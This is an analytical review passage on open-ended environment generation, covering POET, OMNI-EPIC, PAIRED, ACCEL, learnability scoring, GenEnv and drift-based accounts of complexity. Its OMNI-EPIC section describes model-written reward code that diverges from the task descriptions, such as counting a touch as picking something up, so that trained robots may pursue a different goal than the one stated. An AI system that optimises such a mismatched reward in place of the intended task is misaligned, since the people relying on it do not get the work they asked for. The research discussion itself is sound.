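A count that levels off may mean that the space is exhausted, that the agents can't learn any more, or that the population is too small to find what remains. The walkers in the original and enhanced systems had the same network, so their capacity can't explain the difference between the two curves, though it may limit both.

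### Terrain described in words

*LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) replaced the networks that generate terrain in Enhanced POET with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. The experiments used Evolution Gym, a benchmark in which soft robots move over ground made of small blocks. Each terrain is encoded as a grid of characters, with H for a rigid block, S for a soft one and a hyphen for empty space.

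Aki and colleagues built example courses by hand, wrote a caption for each and trained the model further on these pairs. The model could then turn a request such as "environment with many holes" into a grid, although some grids had the wrong size or invalid symbols and a program had to correct them. To mutate a course, the system sends the original request again half the time and relies on the randomness of the model's output. The other half, it first has a language model alter the request. Mutation therefore works on ideas such as "mountains", whereas Enhanced POET mutates the weights of a network.

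Aki and colleagues ran their system and Enhanced POET for 100 rounds each, which produced 97 and 95 courses respectively. They then trained new agents on each course separately, five times, and subtracted the best of those results from the score reached within the evolving system. The average gain was 1.11 ± 0.42 with the language model, 34 per cent higher than the 0.83 ± 0.42 with terrain networks. The two ranges overlap widely, and the researchers acknowledge the high uncertainty. They take the larger gain as a sign of more diverse terrain, but this evidence is indirect, because terrain that happened to be especially hard for separately trained agents would also raise the gain.

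The model generated recognisable courses for "pyramid" and "spiky", although neither word appeared in the captions. But the goal did not change, since an agent's score was still the distance it travelled.

### Challenges that come with their own rewards

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) went further and used program code as the encoding. A language model writes each challenge, including its reward function, as a Python program for a physics simulator. The learner is a simulated wheeled robot that can drive forwards and backwards, turn and jump. The system starts from three tasks described in advance and repeats these steps.

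1. It picks a task at random from its archive, retrieves the most similar tasks, both learned and failed, and gives them to a language model with a request for a new task that is learnable and interesting.
2. A language model turns the description into code for the world, the reward, the end of an attempt and a check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
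3. Another model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is interesting. The system discards the task if the verdict is no.
4. A robot trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the controller for the most similar task already learned.
5. If the robot passes the success check, the task joins the archive as learned. If it fails, the model revises the task, and after repeated failure the task joins the archive as failed.

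All the tests are pass-or-fail, and none ranks the tasks. A failed task remains useful because it shows the model in later rounds what to avoid. For example, after the robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

Writing challenges as code lets the goal vary. Faldor and colleagues give the example of a simulated world with a ball and a moving target. One program could reward the robot when the ball hits the target, and another could use the same world but penalise any contact between the two. In the terms of Colas and colleagues, this changes the goal and not only the task, whereas POET never changes the goal.

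But a task's description and its reward may not match, because a model writes the description first and the reward function afterwards. In one proposed task, the robot has to clear a building site by picking up 15 pieces of debris and putting them in the right bins. The robot can't pick anything up, and the code counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it. In another task, the robot has to knock down a tower of blocks. The code gives a point for every step the robot stays on the platform and ends the attempt when the tower is down, so the robot stops getting these points when it finishes the task. The code also rewards lowering the tower, which may outweigh the lost points. In cases like these, training may give the robot a different goal from the one in the description.

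The success check is imperfect too. When 50 people watched videos of the robot's attempts, their judgements agreed with the check 72.7 per cent of the time. So some tasks in the archive probably have the wrong label, and the model uses those labels when it proposes the next task.

### A model's idea of what is interesting

The space is so large that a test of difficulty alone lets through endless trivial variations. A robot could learn to kick a ball into a goal, then into a goal slightly further to the left, and so on. Researchers have struggled to write a formula for what makes a task interesting. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a language model instead, on the grounds that a model trained on large amounts of human writing has absorbed what people tend to find interesting. In its experiments, this worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was learning.

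Faldor and colleagues use such a model twice, when the system proposes a task and when it checks the result. They compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that didn't use interestingness. To measure diversity, they mapped each task's description and code to a point on a plane, then counted the grid cells that contained at least one task. The full system filled more cells than either of the others. They report *p* < 0.05, but with only three runs of each system, an exact version of their test can't give a value below 0.05, even if every run of one system beats every run of the other. The trend is credible, but the *p*-value adds little evidence for it.

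They also added a third condition to the ANNECS count: a model must rate the new task as interesting compared with the solved ones. In five runs of each system with actual training, the full system scored significantly higher on this count than both alternatives. But the third condition made no difference to the full system's count, because the model rated every learned task as interesting. This is to be expected, since one model had already been used to propose interesting tasks and another to filter them. The full system also did better on the original count, and that result is more informative.

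The check on finished tasks seems to have removed very little. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected 1. Because 22 of 23 candidates passed, passing the check supplies about 0.06 of a bit of information. Proposing the tasks narrowed the possibilities far more. There are about 10³⁹ ways to fill a line of 20 characters, and almost none would run as code, so randomly mutating the text would rarely produce a working program. The language model mostly proposes programs from the tiny fraction that run and make sense to people.

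Small changes to the proposal step had large effects, as the next table shows.

| Version of the task generator | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Random examples from the archive instead of similar ones | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

These are single runs, so the exact figures mean little. In the last comparison, the revised instructions also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which would tend to make tasks harder. Still, all four versions used the same encoding, simulator and robot, so a drop from 16 tasks to none shows how much can depend on a few lines of instructions.

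Those instructions also narrow the space directly. They forbid mazes and tasks that involve picking things up, and they count a task as interesting if humans would consider it useful. A maze is easy to write in Python, but a run that follows the instructions will never contain one. The simulator and the robot limit the space further, which is why Faldor and colleagues don't claim that their current system can generate every possible environment.

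The agents' history also mattered here. The median share of tasks learned was 63.2 per cent when each robot started from an earlier robot's controller and 36.8 per cent when every robot started from scratch. The confidence intervals overlap (42.1 to 69.5 and 31.6 to 53.7), but the difference is in the same direction as the evidence from POET.

### Systems from 2026

Newer systems use stronger models to build more elaborate worlds. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the agents' controllers as Python programs, and the system selects environments that the current agents find difficult. The environments include mazes with locked doors, two-dimensional obstacle fields and city driving. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) describes a coding agent that builds three-dimensional worlds in a commercial game engine and adjusts them to a learner's results.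 Learners trained in these adaptive worlds had a success rate 18 points higher than those trained in fixed ones, and 40 points higher than an untrained agent.

COvolve and *SIMWORLD STUDIO* vary the goal less than OMNI-EPIC does. In COvolve's mazes and obstacle fields, the agent always has to reach a goal location. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* tests two kinds of navigation, to a set of coordinates and to a named object. However, its coding agent writes new tools for itself and keeps them for later worlds, so the proposal mechanism changes during use. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that where agents and environments evolve together, people still generally design the mechanism that changes them. A program that can revise its own tools goes slightly beyond this, though people still wrote the rules for revising them.

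It is still hard to tell how much variety any of these systems produces. Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), finds that methods for checking whether a generated environment is correct are well established, but that research on measuring diversity and complexity is less advanced.

### Invention or sampling?

A language model's proposals draw on what it learned from human text, so it is unclear whether they are inventions or only samples of ideas that people already had.

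Faldor and colleagues argue that their system invented new environments. They searched for these environments online and couldn't find them. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, yet the system later proposed moving platforms, buttons and levers. After robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, it proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. The model's training data couldn't have shown which tasks these robots would learn, so the sequence of tasks depended partly on what happened during the run.

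The case for sampling starts from the tendency of language models to repeat themselves. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) explains that a model draws its outputs from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on training data that many models share, so repetition should be expected unless something actively diversifies the process. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews evidence that repeated outputs from one model converge on the same ideas, and that separately trained models give similar answers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) measures this repetition with a test of divergent thinking that asks for unrelated words. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 per cent of its answers. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families tested.

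The evidence for invention is weaker than it looks. Failing to find an identical environment is weak evidence, since almost any long program is unique. An environment with a bulldozer and three bins can be new in every detail and still follow a familiar pattern. Moving platforms and levers are standard in video games, which the instructions suggest as a source of inspiration. LLM-POET's spiky terrain has the same problem, because the word "spiky" was missing from the captions but surely appeared in GPT-3.5's earlier training data.

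However, a sampled challenge can still be an invention. POET's mutations are also draws from a fixed distribution, yet ordinary training could not solve its later courses. The deciding factor is whether the draws build on one another. OMNI-EPIC's archive makes this possible, and the system produced less variety without it. But the archive doesn't change the language model, so each proposal still depends on old training and a handful of examples. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls it an open problem to generate new tasks that lead to continued progress. Faldor and colleagues only hypothesize that longer runs would keep producing new environments.

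Their longest run had 200 iterations, without any training, which is too short to tell whether new kinds of task would keep appearing. Suppose a model drew at random from only 1,000 kinds of task. About 181 of its first 200 proposals would be of a new kind, so it would look as if the supply were endless. After 2,800 proposals, only about 11 of the next 200 would be new.

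## What changes when challenges are scored instead of merely passed?

Under a pass band such as POET's, a challenge that an agent solves one time in ten counts the same as one it solves half the time. Many other systems score each challenge by how much the agent could gain from it, and train the agent on the highest-scoring ones. Scoring changes how fast agents learn, and may also change how many kinds of challenge survive.

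### Goals of intermediate difficulty

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) applied a pass-or-fail test to goals themselves. One of their agents was a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot receives a target position and earns a reward of 1 if it gets close enough before time runs out, and 0 otherwise, so its average reward for a goal equals its success rate. A goal passes if that rate is between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes goals that almost never earn the robot a reward to learn from and goals that leave it little to learn. Florensa and colleagues report essentially the same results for any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit over 0.75.

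The program repeats four steps.

1. A neural network, the generator, proposes target positions. The program mixes these with positions from earlier rounds, so that the robot doesn't forget how to reach them.
2. The robot trains on the mixture.
3. The program measures the robot's success rate on each goal and labels the goal as a pass or a fail.
4. The generator trains on these labels, with the help of a second network that learns to tell passing goals from the rest.

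The test therefore acts on the goal generator. A goal that passes makes the generator more likely to propose similar goals, rather than producing mutated offspring. Only about 20 per cent of the generator's goals fell inside the band, but this was enough to speed up learning considerably. In a maze with several paths, a simpler agent's average success over all the positions it could reach rose from 1.4 to 98 per cent in 100 rounds.

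When Florensa and colleagues also trained the generator on every goal the robot had attempted, including those that failed the test, the robot learned more slowly. Only the labels changed, so this is good evidence that a band works better than no test.

These are new goals in the sense of Colas and colleagues, because each target position comes with its own reward. But the engineers fixed the family of goals in advance. Every goal is a place to reach, so no run will produce the goal of staying away from a place or of mapping the maze.

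### Regret

A challenge can pass the band only if the agent already succeeds now and then. Regret avoids this requirement. It is the gap between the best return anyone could achieve on a challenge and the return the agent gets:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching a maze's exit. Its regret is 1 − 1 = 0 if it always gets out, and 0 − 0 = 0 if the maze has no exit. If there is an exit, its regret is 0.8 when it gets out two times in ten and 1 when it never does. Selecting for high regret would keep a maze like C′, which minimal criterion coevolution deletes. But it would leave out impossible mazes, which a search for the agent's lowest score would favour.

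Regret also comes with a theoretical guarantee for a game in which a teacher picks challenges to raise a student's regret and the student learns to lower it. If they reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the student's worst regret over all challenges is as low as it can be. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium. For most interesting challenges, nobody knows the best achievable return, so a program has to estimate it.

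*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which uses a second learner to estimate regret, the gap between a learner's return and the best possible return. A teacher network builds environments for a protagonist and an antagonist, and earns the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. If the antagonist scores 0.7 and the protagonist 0.2, the teacher earns 0.5. If neither can solve the environment, the teacher earns nothing. As the protagonist masters simple environments, the teacher has to build harder ones that the antagonist can still solve. In their experiments, PAIRED's agents learned more complex behaviour, and did better in unfamiliar environments, than agents trained on random environments, on environments built to defeat them, or with a population method modelled on POET.

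Later results were less favourable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on 12 mazes that the agents had not seen in training. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 39 per cent of their attempts, against 5 per cent for agents trained on mazes built to defeat them and 62 per cent for agents trained on random mazes. Selecting mazes by regret worked much better than selecting them for difficulty alone, as the theory predicts, but worse than not selecting them, even though PAIRED's agents had trained for longer than those on random mazes. The teacher was probably the weak point, because it gets little feedback on each of the many choices it makes when building an environment. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) brought PAIRED roughly level with the best rival methods through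 changes that included a bonus for varied choices by the teacher and the learners.

### ACCEL

Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the teacher with evolution. Their system, ACCEL, trains a single agent and keeps a store of challenges with high estimated regret. In some cycles, it draws a new challenge, tests the agent on it without training, and stores the challenge if its estimated regret is high enough. In the others, it trains the agent on a stored challenge, makes a few random edits to that challenge, such as adding or removing a wall, and tests the agent on the result.

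The regret estimate, called positive value loss, is based on the agent's predictions, at each moment, of how much reward it will still collect. It averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed these predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. If the differences at four moments are +3, −2, +1 and 0, the estimate is (3 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1. The idea is that an agent that does better than it predicted still has something to learn.

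ACCEL's agents solved 90 per cent of their attempts on the same 12 mazes. Prioritised level replay (PLR), which stores random mazes with high estimated regret but never edits them, reached 71 per cent. Since both methods score mazes by the same kind of estimate, much of ACCEL's advantage came from how it generates new mazes. After a shorter training period, a version whose editor learned to raise estimated regret reached 74 per cent, slightly below the 79 per cent reached with random edits.

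### ACCEL and POET on the same walker

Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained ACCEL on POET's two-legged walker, using the same five kinds of terrain setting and the same thresholds for a challenging course. As training went on, a growing share of ACCEL's stored courses met all three thresholds for "extremely challenging". POET had produced none without transfer. ACCEL has no transfer, novelty ranking or preset range of acceptable rewards.

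ACCEL also needed far less computation than POET, running on one graphics processor where POET had used 256 processor cores. In a related experiment with more terrain settings, ACCEL used 2.07 billion simulated time steps. Parker-Holder and colleagues report this as under 0.05 per cent of POET's steps in one place and under 0.5 per cent in another. The second figure fits POET's published settings better. With 25,200 iterations, up to 20 courses, 512 altered networks per course and up to 2,000 steps per attempt, POET's ordinary training took at most about 516 billion steps, and 2.07 billion is 0.4 per cent of that. Counting POET's transfers would lower the share somewhat, but not to 0.05 per cent.

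ACCEL's agents were less impressive than its courses. On newly generated courses that met all three thresholds, they succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 1 per cent for PLR's agents. Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested ACCEL's agents on the settings of six extremely challenging courses that POET had solved. Average success ranged from zero to 12 per cent, though nine of ACCEL's ten runs solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. This test was harder than the one POET's walkers had faced, because POET trains a separate walker on each fixed layout, whereas ACCEL trains one walker to handle all courses, and its agents met a new layout on each attempt.

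The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of regret itself. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not rerun POET, and ACCEL differs from it in learning algorithm, number of agents and use of transfer, as well as in how it selects courses. Any of these differences could account for much of the saving.

### What the regret estimates measured

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the estimates used by PLR and ACCEL track what an agent can learn from a challenge. Their main test was a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting anything, guided by laser distance readings. They measured how much it could learn with a quantity called learnability:

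learnability = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the agent's success rate. The first factor is how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve.

Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 challenges spread evenly over the range of success rates and calculated two common regret estimates for each. One, which compares the robot's predictions with its best return so far, did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. The other, ACCEL's positive value loss, correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that challenges the robot had already mastered often scored highly. They suspect that inaccurate predictions are the cause, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't predict its future rewards well.

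They also examined the challenges that each method had stored, averaging over the whole of training.

| Challenges | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR, best return so far | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, best return so far | 0.01 | 97% |
| Random | 0.01 | 69% |
| Selected for learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

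The regret methods stored challenges that were about as learnable as random ones, and the agent had already mastered more of the stored ones. Training may explain part of this, since an agent soon masters what it practises. But even the 50 stored challenges with the highest regret estimates had low learnability, so the estimates did not identify the useful challenges in the store.

True regret worked much better than the estimates of it. In one experiment, Rutherford and colleagues allowed only solvable challenges, so the best achievable success rate was always 1 and regret was simply 1 − *p*. Selecting challenges by true regret then worked as well as selecting them by learnability. This result counts against the estimates used in place of regret, but not against the theory behind PAIRED and ACCEL. Selecting by 1 − *p* without first removing the unsolvable challenges worked poorly, because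 those challenges got the highest score.

### Learnability beside a pass band

The next table compares a band of 0.1 to 0.9 with two scores. The last column assumes that the challenge is solvable.

| Success rate | Band | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fail | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | fail | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | pass | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | pass | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | pass | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |
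| 1 | fail | 0 | 0 |

The band treats challenges with success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 alike. Learnability ranks 0.5 well above the other two, which tie, while regret ranks 0.1 first and 0.9 last. The three methods match only on challenges the agent has mastered, which the band rejects and the two scores rank last. The band also rejects a solvable maze that the agent never gets through, and learnability gives it the lowest score, even though its regret is the highest possible.

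Rutherford and colleagues built a simple method on this score. In the version for a single robot, the program tries the robot on 5,000 random challenges, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, trains on random draws from those for 50 updates and then starts again. The extra trials take little time because thousands of them run in parallel and the robot doesn't learn from them. A run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL, so the team shortened its own method's training to make up the difference.

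The researchers tested each trained robot on 10,000 random solvable challenges. Average success was similar for all the methods, but on their worst challenges, robots trained using the learnability score did better than those trained with random selection, PLR or ACCEL. So the score mainly reduced the number of situations in which the robot did badly.

### Changing only the test

Most comparisons in this field change several things at once, but Rutherford and colleagues isolated the effect of the score by keeping their method the same and replacing *p*(1 − *p*) with other rules. All of these rules gave a score of zero to challenges that the agent always or never solved. One rule scored all other challenges equally, which turns the criterion into a pass band for *p* from just above 0 to just below 1.

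The band did worse than learnability but beat all the regret methods, both for the wheeled robot and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with millions of combinations of rules and goals. Excluding the hopeless and the mastered challenges was therefore enough to outperform the earlier methods, and ranking the rest improved results further.

A rough calculation suggests why the band did so well. Keeping 100 challenges out of 5,000 narrows the choice by log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits. Random challenges had a mean learnability of about 0.01. If the challenges that the agent solves only some of the time average 0.15, a figure chosen here for illustration, they make up only about one in 15 random challenges. In that case, the band accounts for about 3.9 bits of the narrowing and the ranking for the other 1.7.

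The shape of the score also matters, as the other rules show. A score that was highest for the hardest challenges, much like true regret, worked about as well as learnability for the wheeled robot but poorly in XLand-Minigrid. One that was highest for the easiest challenges was clearly worse for the robot but came closest to learnability in XLand-Minigrid. When the team varied the success rate at which the robot's score peaked, 0.6 worked best and 0.99 worked badly. A designer who replaces a band with a score has to decide which passing challenges should count for more, and the right answer can differ between domains, though learnability was the safest choice of those the team tried.

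Rutherford and colleagues also replaced the regret estimate in PLR and ACCEL with learnability, and both methods improved. The experiment compares one score with another, so it isn't evidence about bands, but it confirms that the regret estimate had held the earlier methods back.

### A simulator that aims for half

Language-model agents raise the same choice. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained two language models together. One, the simulator, writes tasks such as calling a piece of software with the right arguments, and the other tries to solve them. The simulator earns the most when the agent solves half of a batch:

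reward = exp[−β(*p* − 0.5)²]

Here *p* is the share of the batch that the agent solved, and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target. Because *p*(1 − *p*) equals 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)², this reward ranks batches exactly as learnability does. Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the target. Under certain assumptions, the strength of the training signal the agent gets from a task is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

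GenEnv combines this score with a strict pass-or-fail filter. The simulator learns only from batches on which the agent's success rate was between 0.4 and 0.6, each weighted by *e* raised to the power of its reward. Since the reward is between 0 and 1, no batch can count more than 2.72 times as much as another, so the filter may well influence what the simulator learns more than the score does. The filter is also noisy when batches are small. If a batch had ten tasks and the agent's true success rate were exactly 0.5, the measured rate would still fall outside the limits about a third of the time.

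The agent's success rate on the simulator's tasks began at 13.8 per cent, then stayed between roughly 40 and 60 per cent for most of training. Meanwhile, the average length of the answers the tasks required grew from 137 to 204 tokens (words or parts of words), which suggests that the tasks became harder as the agent improved. The agent's average score across five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, where its score rose from 14.2 to 54.5. On a travel-planning benchmark, its score rose only from 14.3 to 16.6.

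Much of this could come from having fresh tasks to practise on, so a better comparison is with a simulator that kept writing new tasks but received no training. GenEnv did 12.3 per cent better than that. It also scored 0.458 on a validation test, against 0.438 for an agent trained on about 3.3 times as much synthetic data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Guo and colleagues did not try the filter without the score, so their results show that aiming for intermediate difficulty helps, but not whether ranking tasks within that range helps further.

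The approach has since spread. In an August 2026 survey, Zong and colleagues list several other systems that adjust the difficulty of tool-use tasks to the agent's success rate, and others that turn an agent's failures into new tasks.

### A game between environments and policies

COvolve selects for difficulty more directly. Sygkounas and colleagues set it up as a zero-sum game between the environments and the controllers that its language model writes, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Each round has four steps.

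1. The language model writes several variants of the current policy, the program that controls the agent, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. The system tests every policy it has kept in every environment it has kept, and enters the success rates in a table.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result over all these environments.
4. The language model writes several variants of the newest environment, and the system keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

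In an invented example, an agent has two policies and faces two mazes. The older policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time in maze 1 and 30 per cent in maze 2, while the newer one succeeds 40 per cent of the time in maze 1 and 80 per cent in maze 2. If the agent uses only the newer policy, its guaranteed success rate across the two mazes is only 40 per cent. If it uses the older policy for 40 per cent of its attempts in each maze and the newer one for the rest, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time in both (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 in maze 1, and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 in maze 2).

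The score rewards difficulty without limit, so an environment that no policy could ever solve would win step 4 every time. COvolve prevents this with a pass-or-fail minimal criterion. The model must build environments from functions that keep them feasible, and the system never tests environments that break the rules. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest regret as a possible replacement for these hand-written rules.

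The environments became more complex, and the mixture could still handle old ones, while the newest policy alone tended to lose that ability. In a driving simulator, on a town not used in the game, the mixture succeeded 71 per cent of the time, the newest policy 62 per cent, and a mixture with equal shares 13 per cent. In three standard mazes, both the calculated mixture and the newest policy succeeded every time. These averages cover only two runs, so the 9-point difference in driving is weak evidence for the calculated mixture, though the failure of equal shares is clear enough. The model failed to write a working policy for the hardest environment without the intermediate ones, much as direct training had failed on POET's late courses.

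*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the agent's weaknesses instead of individual challenges. The agent is a courier in a simulated city that has to choose orders, plan routes and manage its energy over a whole shift. After every 200 training attempts, the system measures how often the agent fails at obeying traffic signals, getting round obstacles and planning several orders at once. It then devotes 70 per cent of the training to these skills, giving the weaker ones more practice, and draws the rest from the ordinary mix. A pass-or-fail filter keeps only shifts that an agent can complete safely and at a profit. After 100 updates with the same number of attempts, the agent earned 18 per cent more than one trained on uniformly sampled shifts and 10 per cent more than one trained on a fixed curriculum. The system decides how much practice each skill gets, but Kang and colleagues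 chose the three skills.

### Fewer kinds of survivor?

Scoring challenges can clearly speed up learning. There is a simple reason to expect it to reduce their variety too, although this is harder to establish. Suppose 300 mazes fall within the accepted band of success rates: 200 open rooms that the agent solves half the time and 100 winding corridors that it solves one time in five. A random draw of 100 mazes would contain about 33 corridors. Choosing the 100 with the highest learnability would take only rooms, because each room scores 0.25 and each corridor 0.16.

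This narrowing may not last. Once the agent solves nine rooms in ten, a room scores only 0.09 and the corridors rank highest. A score that depends on the agent's current ability can therefore favour different kinds of challenge in turn, as long as the neglected kinds are still available. Rutherford and colleagues' method draws 5,000 new random challenges each time, so corridors would always be available. A system that breeds new challenges only from its high scorers could lose corridors permanently.

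ACCEL shows signs of that problem. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a store of 4,000 challenges that received no new random ones with a store of 10,000 that did. In the smaller store, far more of the highest-scoring challenges descended from just ten ancestors, and the agent trained on it did worse in tests. Parker-Holder and colleagues expect larger spaces to need some way of promoting diversity, and mention Enhanced POET's novelty measure as a candidate. But variety doesn't always help training. Rutherford and colleagues found that their wheeled robot did better when they kept only the 100 most learnable challenges than when they kept 1,000.

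Rutherford and colleagues changed only the test and found that a score trained a more robust agent than a band in two domains. That is a good reason for a designer who wants a capable agent to use a score. But the experiment can't settle which rule is better for a process meant to keep producing new kinds of challenge, because they measured how well the agents performed and did not count how many kinds of challenge survived under each rule.

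## Is what survives a weak test just chance?

In their paper on Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues say a sceptic might think the system wanders through the space of problems almost at random, since nobody can predict what a run will find. They reply that their walkers learned to cross ground as broken as dried lava, to walk quickly on flat ground with alternating steps and to brace for landing after a long fall. They call these skills meaningful and say that no other workable method seems to teach them from scratch.

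This is a good answer about the walkers but a weak one about the courses. Training moves each walker's weights towards higher scores, so its skills were never likely to look random. But if the program had picked courses at random from those within its score limits, the walkers might still have learned much the same skills, by the random walk that the sceptic suspects. The failure of direct training on late courses shows that walkers needed experience of other courses, but a random series might have provided it. None of the controls in the paper's main text lets courses survive at random while keeping the rest of POET.

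Random survival can produce a branching family tree, so the tree of courses that Wang and colleagues also point to is limited evidence, even though its deep, nested branches resemble those of living species. Their count of novel challenges is better evidence. A course counts only if no walker produced so far finds it too easy, so the count would not have kept rising for 60,000 iterations if the run had only gone back and forth among familiar challenges. The count still doesn't show why the run kept finding new ones.

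### Chance and dynamics

Chance enters a run through variation and sampling. A mutation in POET widens or narrows a gap whether or not any walker would benefit, and the program picks eligible parents at random. The dynamics that result from many such events are still regular. Nobody can predict the path of one ink molecule in a glass of water, but the ink spreads through the glass every time.

Repeated runs with different random seeds, like the forked copies that Ecoffet and colleagues suggest, help to separate the two. A result that keeps recurring, such as Chromaria's black ring, needs an explanation other than chance. The answer also depends on the level of detail. Two POET runs will hardly ever produce the same course, but both will produce rough ground. (Chance in this statistical sense is not the same as the luck that some philosophers think undermines authorship.)

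### A random walk above a floor

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life could have become more complex on average without any pressure towards complexity. The first organisms were about as simple as living things can be, so there was far more room to become complex than to become simpler. Gould compared this to a drunkard's walk beside a wall. The biologist Daniel McShea called such trends passive, as opposed to driven trends, where most lineages tend to change in the same direction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes passive trends as diffusion from a fixed boundary, and notes Gould's warning that people often watch only the leading edge of a spreading group and mistake its advance for a general trend.

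The arithmetic is simple. A lineage starts at height 0 and moves up or down by one unit at each step, with equal probability. At height 0 it can only move up. Its height then behaves like the distance from zero of an ordinary random walk without a floor. After *t* steps, such a walk has a typical spread of √*t*, and its average distance from zero is about 0.8 times that:

mean height ≈ √(2*t*/π)

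| Steps | Mean height | Highest of 1,000 lineages, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 340 |

Nothing in this process favours height. After 10,000 steps, about 9 per cent of lineages are still at height 10 or below, and a lineage at height 80 is as likely to go down as up at the next step. Someone who saw only the highest lineage at each date would still conclude that something was pushing it upwards.

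Mazes can gain walls in the same way. Suppose a maze starts with no internal walls and each mutation adds or removes one with equal probability. If every mutant passes the test, the maze will have about 8 walls on average after 100 mutations, even though the test does not select for complexity. Wang and colleagues had this kind of rise in mind when they complained that complexity in minimal criterion coevolution could increase only through drift.

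POET also starts at the minimum roughness, with a flat course, so some of the increase in roughness would probably occur even if courses survived at random. But its admission test rejects courses that the current walkers find too easy, so the lower limit on difficulty rises as they improve. Gould's wall stays fixed, as does the lower limit in minimal criterion coevolution, where easy corridors can always pass.

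### Evolvability without competition

Drift can also change what a population is able to produce. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) asked whether evolvability could increase without any pressure to adapt. They define evolvability as the capacity to generate heritable variation in form or behaviour.

Their simplest model has 40,000 organisms on a grid, where each square is a niche. An organism inherits a niche and an evolvability, which is the probability that its niche will shift by one square in a generation. Every organism starts in the central square with an evolvability of 0.05. In each generation, an organism's evolvability has a 1 per cent chance of changing, by up to 0.005 in either direction. An organism's niche and evolvability don't affect whether it survives.

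The organisms' mean evolvability, averaged over 50 runs, had not risen significantly after 3,000 generations. But it had risen significantly when Lehman and Stanley averaged first within each niche and then across niches. The organisms that happened to become more evolvable had moved further and spread over more squares, while the others stayed crowded near the centre. Suppose 50 organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 share one niche and another 50 with 0.06 are spread over nine others. The mean is 0.05 across organisms but 0.058 across niches. Someone who sampled one organism from each niche would therefore see an increase that had not happened in the population as a whole.

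The same pattern appeared in simulated robots in a maze. Each robot's neural network had 18 possible connections, each of which could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. A robot's niche was the square of a 20-by-20 grid where it stopped, and its evolvability was the number of different squares it could reach through a change to one connection. Two million robots evolved by genetic drift for 250 generations in each of 50 runs. Evolvability rose when averaged over niches, but not when averaged over robots.

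In a second set of models, evolvability rose in the population itself. The abstract version starts with one organism. Every organism has two offspring, and each niche holds at most five individuals. An offspring that lands in a full niche dies, whatever its other qualities. Evolvable lines find empty niches more often, so more of their offspring survive. Lehman and Stanley found the same effect in robots evolved with NEAT, over 50 runs of 50,000 evaluations each. As a control, they assigned robots to niches at random, which kept the limits on capacity but removed the link between niche and behaviour. After the first 2,500 evaluations, evolvability was significantly higher when niches depended on behaviour.

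This control is strong evidence that the rise came from colonising new kinds of behaviour. Whether it happened without selection depends on how selection is defined. No organism outcompetes another within a niche, which is what Lehman and Stanley mean by a lack of pressure to adapt. But evolvable lines leave more survivors and pass on their evolvability, which many biologists would call selection. Lehman and Stanley themselves write that population growth rewards evolvability indirectly.

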